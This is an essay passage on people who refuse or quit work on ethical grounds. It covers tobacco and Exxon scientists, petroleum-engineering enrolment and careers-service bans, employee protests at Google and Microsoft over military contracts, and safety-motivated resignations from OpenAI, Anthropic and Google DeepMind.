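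In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Two weeks later DeNoble described his rat experiments to the same subcommittee, after its chairman pressed Philip Morris to release him from the agreement.

Jeffrey Wigand became head of research at another company, Brown & Williamson, in 1989 and hoped to develop a safer cigarette. He later testified that a company lawyer had edited the minutes of a scientific meeting, and that managers refused to remove a flavouring from pipe tobacco after he warned them it had caused tumours in rodents. The company dismissed him in March 1993. He secretly advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave evidence in a lawsuit brought by Mississippi in November 1995, and appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes* in February 1996. Brown & Williamson sued him and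 gave journalists a 500-page file attacking his character.

Neither man strictly refused to work in his industry, because their employers ended their jobs. They changed very little while they were at the companies. They became influential afterward, but only because they had worked there, much as Rotblat's time at Los Alamos gave him standing at Russell's press conference.

DeNoble and Wigand were only part of the cause of what followed. The FDA had said in February 1994, before either man spoke in public, that it might regulate cigarettes as drugs. Mississippi sued in May 1994, a year and a half before Wigand testified. That spring, Congress and the press also obtained thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files that a paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied. DeNoble and Wigand could explain such documents, and the two men helped the FDA argue that companies deliberately used cigarettes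 to deliver nicotine. The agency claimed authority over cigarettes on that basis in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none. Congress granted the authority in 2009.

Lawsuits produced the binding changes of the 1990s. Under the 1998 settlement, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards and close the three research bodies. The disclosures strengthened the states' cases, but without the courts, Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson could have waited for the publicity to fade.

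### Exxon's accurate scientists

Philip Morris hid DeNoble's work, but Exxon let its climate scientists publish some of theirs. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes assessed the quality of this work in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, and found 16 projections of global temperature in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, mostly with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

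The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed. Ten of the 16, or 63 per cent, matched it within the margin of uncertainty. Twelve matched when the researchers allowed for differences between the greenhouse gas levels the scientists had assumed and the actual levels. Several projections came from the same graph, with high, low and central assumptions. If each graph or table counts once, ten of 12 matched, or 83 per cent, the study's highest figure.

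They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with that of a forecast of no warming. If the world warms by 1°C, a projection of 0.8°C is wrong by 0.2°C and the no-warming forecast by 1°C, so the projection scores 80 per cent. Projections from Exxon's own models averaged 72 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for 18 academic and government projections of the same era. The three projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming so much that it scored below zero.

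Two of the three researchers have supported campaigns for universities to sell their oil shares and have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to check which documents they chose, but the projections and the temperatures are both on record.

Exxon's public statements contradicted its scientists for decades. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982 Exxon had projected a difference of 1.3°C. Between 1979 and 1985 its scientists typically estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000. The United Nations climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it,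 but in 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainty limited any objective judgement of the human role.

It is hard to find a major decision that the scientists changed. The most likely candidate is Exxon's decision not to develop Natuna, an Indonesian gas field that is about 70 per cent carbon dioxide. Lenny Bernstein, a former Exxon climate specialist, recalled in a 2014 email that the company first became interested in climate change in 1981 because of the huge emissions the field would cause and the prospect of regulation. Disposing of so much carbon dioxide would have been very expensive, so the scientists may only have confirmed a decision that Exxon would have made on cost alone. If they did influence it, they did so in a case where limiting emissions also spared the company a large expense.

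Academic scientists knew as much about warming as Exxon's scientists did, so the world would have lost little knowledge if Exxon's had refused to work there. Their memos turned out to matter more as legal evidence. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued oil companies for deceiving the public, and they use the internal projections as part of their case. The scientists did not write the memos for lawsuits, and most of them had left the company long before anyone used the memos in one.

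### Fewer petroleum engineers

Oil companies now have far fewer specially trained recruits to choose from than they had a decade ago. American petroleum engineering programmes had a record 11,332 students in the autumn of 2014, when oil was around $100 a barrel, according to *U.S. Students Lose Enthusiasm for Petroleum Degrees* in The Maritime Executive. After the price collapsed, the programmes had 8,712 undergraduates in 2016 and 6,263 in 2017, according to *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* in JPT, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' magazine.

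Moral objections could have contributed to this fall, but any explanation has to start with oil prices. School leavers choose a degree partly on what they have recently heard about jobs, so the table compares each year's intake with the oil price two years earlier. The two-year lag is a guess. The student numbers come from a survey reported by Hart Energy, and the prices are annual averages for Brent crude, a standard grade of oil.

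| Year of entry | First-year petroleum students | Oil price two years earlier | Same price in 2013 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3,206 | $109 | $109 |
| 2022 | 535 | $42 | $38 |
| 2024 | 745 | $101 | $80 |

The oil price is consistent with the direction of both changes in intake, which fell sharply after oil became cheap and rose by 39 per cent once oil was expensive again. But by 2022 the price had recovered to almost three-quarters of its 2013 level after inflation, while intake in 2024 was less than a quarter of its 2015 peak. Differences in which departments answered the survey could explain part of this gap, though probably not most of it.

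Job prospects explain some of the rest. KTRH's *Texas Oil and Gas Exploration Jobs Are Seeing a Decline* (2026) reports that the industry's jobs in Texas fell from more than 300,000 in September 2014 to fewer than 200,000, with over 3,000 lost in 2026. EnergyCapitalHTX's *College enrollment in petroleum programs — including in Texas — sees historic drop* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that enrolment had stopped following the oil price, and that students worried about job security as the world moves to other energy sources. A student who avoids oil because she expects to lose her job at 40 is not refusing on moral grounds, even if she expects to lose it because of climate policy.

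There is also evidence of disapproval. Jennifer Miskimins, who heads the petroleum engineering department at the Colorado School of Mines, told an industry conference that her final-year students' friends still question their choice of subject. She described "a lot of peer pressure", and said many departments now teach students how to defend their degree (JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*). This is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, since the students know people around them think they shouldn't do this work. But Miskimins also said that geology and mining have trouble recruiting because young people see anything underground as old and dirty, which isn't a moral objection either. She estimates that about a fifth of people will never think well of the industry and three-fifths are undecided.

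The newest figures suggest that oil prices and jobs are the main influence on petroleum engineering enrolment from year to year. JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs* attributes a 13 per cent rise in first- and second-year students to strong demand for graduates. Lee's *What's Going On in Petroleum Engineering Education?* (2024) shows undergraduate numbers at Texas A&M University falling from 637 in autumn 2015 to 287 in spring 2023, then recovering to 387 by autumn 2024. Texas Tech University (2025) reported 240 petroleum undergraduates and median starting pay of $104,700. New Mexico Tech's *Degrees Awarded Report* (2026) lists 46 petroleum degrees in 2017–18, three in 2023–24 and 13 in 2025–26. In JPT's *Energizing Tomorrow*, Miskimins, by then the society's president, wrote in 2026 that oil prices greatly affect the number of degrees. A steady moral objection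 could still be keeping enrolment lower than it would otherwise be at any given oil price.

The shortage has not held back American crude oil production, which reached a record in 2024. Miskimins estimated that American employers would have about 1,200 openings a year for petroleum engineers and only about 600 new graduates, and said companies fill the gap mainly by retraining engineers from other fields.

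### Student pledges and career service bans

MIT Divest asks students at the university to pledge not to pursue careers at fossil fuel companies. Other campaigns target businesses that serve the industry. Clean Creatives invites future advertising and public relations staff to turn down fossil fuel clients. In Britain, IBTimes UK's *UK University Students Initiate 'Career Boycott' in Protest Against Barclay's Climate Policies* reports a pledge against the bank and an earlier one, by more than 500 students and recent graduates, against insurers of controversial fossil fuel projects. As with the Star Wars pledge, the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers would have had a job offer to refuse. A pledge made at 20 is also weak evidence of what someone will do at 30, when she may have a mortgage to pay.

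British campaigners have had more success with university careers services. On 28 September 2022, Birkbeck, University of London, became the first to exclude oil, gas and mining recruiters. Green (2022) made the campaign's case in *Birkbeck, University of London becomes first higher education institution*, on behalf of the student charity People & Planet. He argued that universities that had sold their fossil fuel shares should apply the same standard to recruiters, and that jobs in a declining industry were a risky choice for graduates. As a precedent, he cited the 20 institutions that already excluded tobacco companies.

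By April 2025, 11 universities had made the commitment and 22 students' unions supported it, according to People & Planet's *UCL and Bath Students’ Unions Vote to Cut Ties* (2025). Roehampton soon became the twelfth and also excluded arms companies (The Ecologist's *Roehampton joins fossil fuel career boycott*). By December the total was 18, or 12 per cent of the sector (People & Planet's *Manchester Metropolitan University Tops Ranking of 147 UK Universities*, 2025). In three years, the number of fossil fuel bans had almost reached the number of tobacco bans that Green had counted.

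The bans restrict advertising and careers fairs, but People & Planet says that a student who wants to work for an oil company can still discuss it with a careers adviser and take the job. The University of Stirling's *Should fossil fuel recruiters be welcome at career fairs?* sets out critics' arguments that students should make up their own minds, and that only oil companies have the skills and money to develop technologies such as carbon capture. Campaigners answer that carbon capture is unproven and expensive.

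The bans can't have caused the fall in petroleum enrolments described above. Those figures are mostly American, and first-year enrolment was lowest in 2022, the year of the first British ban, then rose as the bans spread. The early bans are often at universities founded since 1992, so the effect on oil companies also depends on how many engineers the companies used to recruit there.

### Which norms moved first

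The public turned away from tobacco before the research profession did. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 25 per cent in 1995, when most journals would still print industry-funded papers. The profession's norm became stricter after the courts had opened the companies' files. The *PLoS Medicine* editorial that announced the journal's ban on such papers began with a study of more than 700 internal BAT documents. Philip Morris changed its public position in October 1999, a year after the settlement with the states, when it acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. This was before most of the journals refused its papers, so their refusal can't have been the reason for the change.

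Fossil fuel norms have changed less than tobacco norms, and in a different order. Climate scientists reached their conclusions decades ago, and universities then changed their investment policies before their recruitment policies. By December 2025, 79 per cent of British universities had promised to exclude fossil fuel companies from their investments, but only 12 per cent excluded their recruiters. People & Planet found that only 6 per cent of the universities that had made the investment promise could show that their portfolios were free of fossil fuels. Petroleum engineers have not adopted a norm of refusing to work in the industry. Their departments now tell students that they can help to fix its problems from inside.

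## Employee protests at technology companies

Software engineers often learn what their work is for only after years in the job, whereas a student who objects to oil can choose another degree. Most of Google's staff had joined a company that sold advertising and gave away useful tools. In March 2018 they learned from the press that it was also helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Employees protested, and within three months Google had agreed to give up the contract. No protest by technology workers against military work has succeeded more clearly since.

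### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to build software that detects and classifies objects in military video. Google signed an 18-month contract that September. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a push by Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, to sell more to the government. Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* reports that documents obtained by the New York Times showed Google trying to keep its role quiet.

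About 4,000 employees (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*) signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the Maven contract at once and adopt a policy against military work. They also warned that Maven could damage Google's "ability to compete for talent". About a dozen employees resigned. In May, Gizmodo (2018) reported that the protests seemed to have had little effect, since Google was still defending the contract and was a leading contender for another large one. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would not renew Maven.

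The employees got less than they had asked for. Google continued working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had not ruled out other military AI contracts. In June 2018, the company published a set of AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It also said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

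In October Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Some Microsoft employees asked their own company to do the same, but Microsoft stayed in and won the contract a year later, as Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*

### Why Google gave way

The signers made up less than 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 people who worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Much larger minorities failed in Centola's naming game, but they had to change what everybody else did, while Google's employees only had to get a few managers to change one decision.

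Gehlbach's model of the threat to leave can be adapted to a petition. Managers who care only about profit should give way if

signers × share who would leave × cost of losing each one > profit from the contract + cost of offending the customer

Suppose 4,000 people sign a petition, managers expect 2 per cent of them to leave, and each departure costs $500,000. The expected loss is $40 million, which is more than the $15 million the contract would earn. If the contract would also lead to $1 billion of further business, the same petition fails. Wide support and scarce skills increase the expected loss from departures, and a small contract reduces the loss from giving in. A specific demand also helps, because managers need to know what would end the protest.

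Technology employees have also protested over issues other than weapons. In November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment. The protest helped end the company's rule that full-time staff settle such disputes in private arbitration. Five times as many people took part as had signed the Maven letter, and Google lost no customers by making the concession.

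Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, explained the early successes with five factors that labour economists use to predict who will win a dispute. He thought four of them favoured AI researchers:

- Online services need constant maintenance, so a company can't stockpile them before a strike. Companies that sell to the public also have more to fear from bad publicity than those with a few large clients.
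- The work required skills that were hard to replace.
- Demand for those skills exceeded supply, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
- Researchers were willing to act together. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

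The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers, because few employees belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

Belfield mostly explained past successes, including the KAIST boycott, so his paper can't establish which factors mattered most. He noted that universities were training many more AI specialists, which would weaken employees' position if supply grew faster than demand. He also noted that a larger workforce might be less united than one whose members had all met at the same small conferences.

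Even in 2020, AI professionals were less united than the Maven letter suggested. That spring Aiken and colleagues emailed a survey to about 4,000 of them at American companies. Of those who answered, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and less than a quarter felt negative. When the researchers described a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent for a project to make American soldiers more effective with augmented reality headsets. People shown a battlefield project most often said they would avoid working on it, and very few said they would resign or protest in public.

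Only 160 people replied, and 19 of them saw the American battlefield project, so the 42 per cent is eight people. But CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, compared it with another and found that most respondents in both were comfortable with defence projects, depending on the use. Employees can therefore gain broader support by opposing a particular use, such as picking targets for drones, than by opposing all military work. The physicists polled about Star Wars similarly distinguished between research and deployment.

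### What became of the programme and the pledge

Google's withdrawal may have slowed Maven for a while in 2019, but it didn't stop the programme. Other large technology companies had also wanted the contract, according to The Intercept (2019), and the work went to the data company Palantir, which became the programme's best-known contractor. Palantir's staff and customers were less likely to object than Google's, and Belfield had used it as his example of a company with little to fear from public opinion, because it relies on a few large clients. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Newsweek reported that November in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

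Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Google replaced its list of forbidden uses with more general language on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), writing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security.

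Hassabis himself had recommended refusal in a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, saying that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet", because they were in short supply. Six years later he helped to remove the rule that Google's researchers had won partly by threatening to leave. The employees had no formal means of stopping him. Managers had written the principles in response to pressure and could rewrite them when it faded.

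By the end of 2018, Google faced another employee protest, this time over Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored Chinese search engine. Two employees warned colleagues that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

### Later protests compared

| Dispute | Demand | Tactics | Employer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Cancel one contract and ban military work | Petition, about a dozen resignations | Defended the contract, then gave way | No renewal, and a pledge that lasted until 2025 |
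| Microsoft and JEDI, 2018 | Withdraw a bid | Open letter | Kept bidding | Microsoft won the contract |
| Google and Nimbus, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Office sit-ins | Dismissed about 50 people | Contract continued |
| Microsoft and Israel, 2025 | Stop serving the Israeli military | Protests, alongside press reports | Dismissed several protesters, later held a review | One unit lost some services |
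| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | Joint letter, a resignation, customer boycott | Apologised | Contract continued, with a promise to renegotiate parts |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Letters, resignations, union campaign | Defended the contract | Contract continued |

In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California to demand an end to Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days, and about 50 in all by the organisers' count. It said they had disrupted their colleagues' work. Joining a sit-in takes more commitment than signing a petition, but it also gives an employer a reason to dismiss people that has nothing to do with their opinions. Google had no such reason to dismiss the 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter.

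Microsoft's decision in 2025 to cut off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, looks more like a success for protest. On 6 August the Guardian reported that the unit was storing millions of intercepted phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* notes that employees and activists also spoke out. Microsoft announced a review nine days after the Guardian's article. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had ended the unit's access to some storage and AI services because the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

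In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject, but he thanked the Guardian and didn't mention the protests. The timing also suggests that the Guardian's article mattered more than the protests, which had gone on for months before it appeared. But the protests may have made the article harder to ignore. Insiders may also have supplied some of the information, since Smith said that the newspaper had relied partly on sources outside Microsoft.

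Unit 8200 seems to have lost little. According to a Guardian extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, sources said the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Lawfare reports that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data before Microsoft acted. The officials had good reason to play down the damage, but their account is consistent with what the Guardian's sources said. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

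### The fight over Google's Pentagon contract

The largest recent dispute began in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. More than 600 Google and OpenAI employees published a joint letter asking both companies to refuse together, because the government was playing them off against each other (WrittenlyHub, *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*).

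Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent those months trying to stop Google from signing. Turner (2026) explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he didn't think the company would care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. He thought it might care about a few people it could hardly replace, above all Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of the team that builds its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In terms of the inequality above, Turner was looking for one signer with a very high replacement cost.

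Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and several senior employees indicated they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner also spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal for a review body under the chief scientist that would advise on contracts. Any decision by managers to overrule the body would have to appear in a yearly report to AI staff. To make the proposal easier to accept, he gave the cloud business two of the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

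Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but didn't take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They never told Turner what they thought of it. Managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign such a deal.

The campaign worried some Pentagon officials. In a March article that Turner quotes, the New York Times reported that they were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. The brief that Dean and other researchers signed added to their fear that Google might back out again. This is good evidence that the Maven protest still affected the industry eight years later, after Google had deleted the pledge. That effect may not have helped the protesters, though, because a customer that has lost a supplier to a staff revolt has good reason to insist on a contract that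 the supplier's staff can't undo.

Google signed its contract with the Pentagon in April. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He read OpenAI's contract as somewhat stricter, at least on domestic surveillance. OpenAI had faced customer boycotts and staff dissent, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

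Nearly 600 Google employees had signed a letter against the contract when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that directors and vice presidents signed it openly. The signers asked Google to turn down all classified work because they saw no other way to be sure it wouldn't contribute to serious harm. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

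### Why employees had lost leverage

Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, and the organiser JS Tan both blame layoffs for part of the change. Nolan told Fortune that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers, and that Google had learned from Maven and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Belfield had named internal mailing lists among the tools that made protest possible. In 2026 some Google employees hadn't heard of the letter.

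The 2026 contract was also harder to protest. Maven was a single project with an end date, so an engineer could refuse to work on it and still do the rest of her job. The new contract covers Gemini, a general-purpose model, so almost anyone who improves Gemini improves what the Pentagon receives. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people without enough oversight. Because the work is classified, employees may never learn of a specific use that would turn their colleagues against the contract.

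Refusing government work would have cost Google more than it did in 2018. If 1,000 employees sign, 2 per cent of them leave, and each departure costs $5 million, the expected loss is $100 million. Google had to weigh such a loss against years of government business and the risk of being treated as Anthropic had been. Turner warned managers in a memo that Google's antitrust cases gave the administration another way to pressure the company.

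Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, so its contract looked ordinary. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An employee who left Google in protest could easily end up at another company on the list.

Google didn't always yield to military pressure. It stopped bidding for a drone contract, which Turner takes as a sign that the company's ethics review can still block a project whose purpose is obvious. He thinks the wider contract avoids such reviews because nobody at Google will be told how the military uses Gemini.

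### People who left and people who stayed

In 2018 the dozen or so employees who resigned were too few to affect Google's ability to do the work. The 4,000 who signed the petition and stayed were a much larger threat, because managers didn't know how many of them would also quit. The resignations probably made that threat more believable by showing that some signers were willing to leave. Google announced its decision about two weeks after the press reported the resignations. They may have influenced the decision, or the petition may have been enough without them, and no public record of the managers' discussions shows which.

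In 2026 the clearest effect on the Pentagon came from people who still worked at Google. Because Dean and his colleagues might still disrupt the contract from inside, they could alarm Pentagon officials by signing a court brief. Turner resigned after Google had signed the contract, too late to influence its terms. A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), but the contract stayed in place.

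Dean left in August, just over three months after the deal. Google should have wanted to avoid his departure more than any other, and by Turner's account Pichai tried to keep him. But nobody has shown that Dean left because of the contract. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job the same day, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a laboratory with plenty of other troubles. Because the final terms contain no binding concession, Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to resign while Google was still negotiating. If he is right, the contract does not show whether such a threat would have worked.

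Turner concludes that staying at a company to influence it from within achieves nothing, since the senior people who stayed did not obtain any binding limits. He may be right about this contract, but he reports that nearly everyone he asked declined to use their influence. The episode is therefore better evidence that senior employees rarely make threats than that managers ignore such threats. He also admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

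Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch said that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses of AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC interviews. Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on managing electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to doubt the company when she learned about Nimbus. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and later urged her colleagues in a farewell letter to "stay human".

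Liguori's departure did affect DeepMind, because she published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a sympathetic account of the staff's campaign, that the company is now looking to amend those clauses, including for people who have already signed them. That would make it easier for current and former employees to criticise it. Publishing the contract would have been much harder for an employee who wanted to keep her job.

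### The union campaign at DeepMind

Liguori had also belonged to a group trying to unionise DeepMind's London office, which lost an organiser but gained publicity when she resigned. The campaign became public in May. Fortune (2026) reported that it would include research strikes, in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Reports put the number of employees covered at 1,000 to 1,200. Google says it has acted in good faith, while the unions say managers treated the talks as a formality.

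A recognised union would change the one factor that Belfield thought favoured employers. It would also give staff a standing organisation, so they would not have to organise from scratch with each contract. DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position than most technology workers because they are hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them and has not laid anyone off in years. Liguori argues that no AI company could withstand a strike by the people who maintain its main model.

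The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially those that would let armed forces automate killing. DeepMind replies that the law entitles a union to negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. That is a serious obstacle, because Britain's compulsory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree to add more. So staff might win the ballot and still need to strike, or threaten to, to secure the right to refuse. That right would protect objectors' consciences and jobs, but DeepMind could still give the work to colleagues who don't object.

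## Departures from AI companies

The researchers who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 objected mainly to its work for the Pentagon. People who left OpenAI and Anthropic in protest have more often objected to the main product, because they thought the companies were rushing to build systems that nobody knows how to control.

### The exit that created Anthropic

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it took safety too lightly. They gave up their say in OpenAI's decisions but hoped to influence it, and the rest of the industry, by competing with it.

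In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives hiring as an example of a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, refusing a job is an effective way to influence an employer when the employer learns exactly why the candidate refused. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has a strong motive to believe that the strategy works.

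At least one practice spread. In September 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, although the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own under certain conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described this as removing a core safety commitment.

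Anthropic also became a strong competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation. Calvin listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing its own chips and a statement that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei called these ordinary business and listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's AI safety law, delaying a powerful model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

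Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, quit around the end of August 2026. He explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he was no longer confident the company's existence made the world better. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should make AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to think that pushing towards AI that improves itself was desirable.

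Zarkesh thinks a sincere belief caused this drift. If employees believe that Anthropic will act better than its rivals, it seems altruistic to keep it ahead, even by compromising on safety. The company then has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify racing them. His test case is OpenAI's decision to publish closely guarded measurements of how fast its underlying models are improving, which he considers a real gesture of good faith. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei devoted only one sentence to it. He concedes that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its own competitive position.

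He also credits Anthropic with valuable research, work on regulation and real sacrifices. His judgment that Anthropic does more harm than good depends on how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without it, which neither he nor Amodei can observe. Carlsmith weighed mostly the same considerations a year earlier and reached the opposite conclusion.

### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups.

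Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He said in a statement carried by the New York Post (2024) that he had lost hope that the company would act responsibly. That August, he told Fortune that about 16 people there still worked on the long-term safety of very powerful AI, down from about 30. If this former employee's estimate is roughly right, OpenAI lost almost half of the staff most likely to object to a dangerous release.

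Some of the researchers who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Leike joined the same month he left, and Jeff Wu, a former member of the Superalignment team, moved there later that year. They could continue their research, but for a competitor. The moves made OpenAI's workforce less worried about catastrophe and Anthropic's more worried, as Schneider's model of attraction and attrition predicts. Neither company has published surveys of its staff from before and after the moves, so the size of the change is unknown.

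The departures produced one clear change. OpenAI had asked people who left to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. When the press reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company released former employees from the agreements. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, kept his shares. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some of its severance agreements, and dropped them that summer after public criticism.

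The connection between the refusal and this result is unusually direct. The demand was specific, OpenAI had little to lose by giving in, and it reversed its policy within about a week of the first report. The change outlasted the dispute, so people who left later could also speak more freely. But the reversal did not commit OpenAI to restoring the safety team or slowing its releases. In June Kokotajlo helped organise a letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for more protection for people who raise concerns.

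### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). His job was to make AI more capable rather than safer. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026.

He later described his reasons to New York Magazine. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about the magazine's interviews, says he was frightened by what Anthropic expected its next models to be able to do. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and supervise the work, but he thought that within one or two model generations, AI might come up with equally good ideas. He decided to leave after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. Some people he had talked to no longer expected regulation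 to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation.

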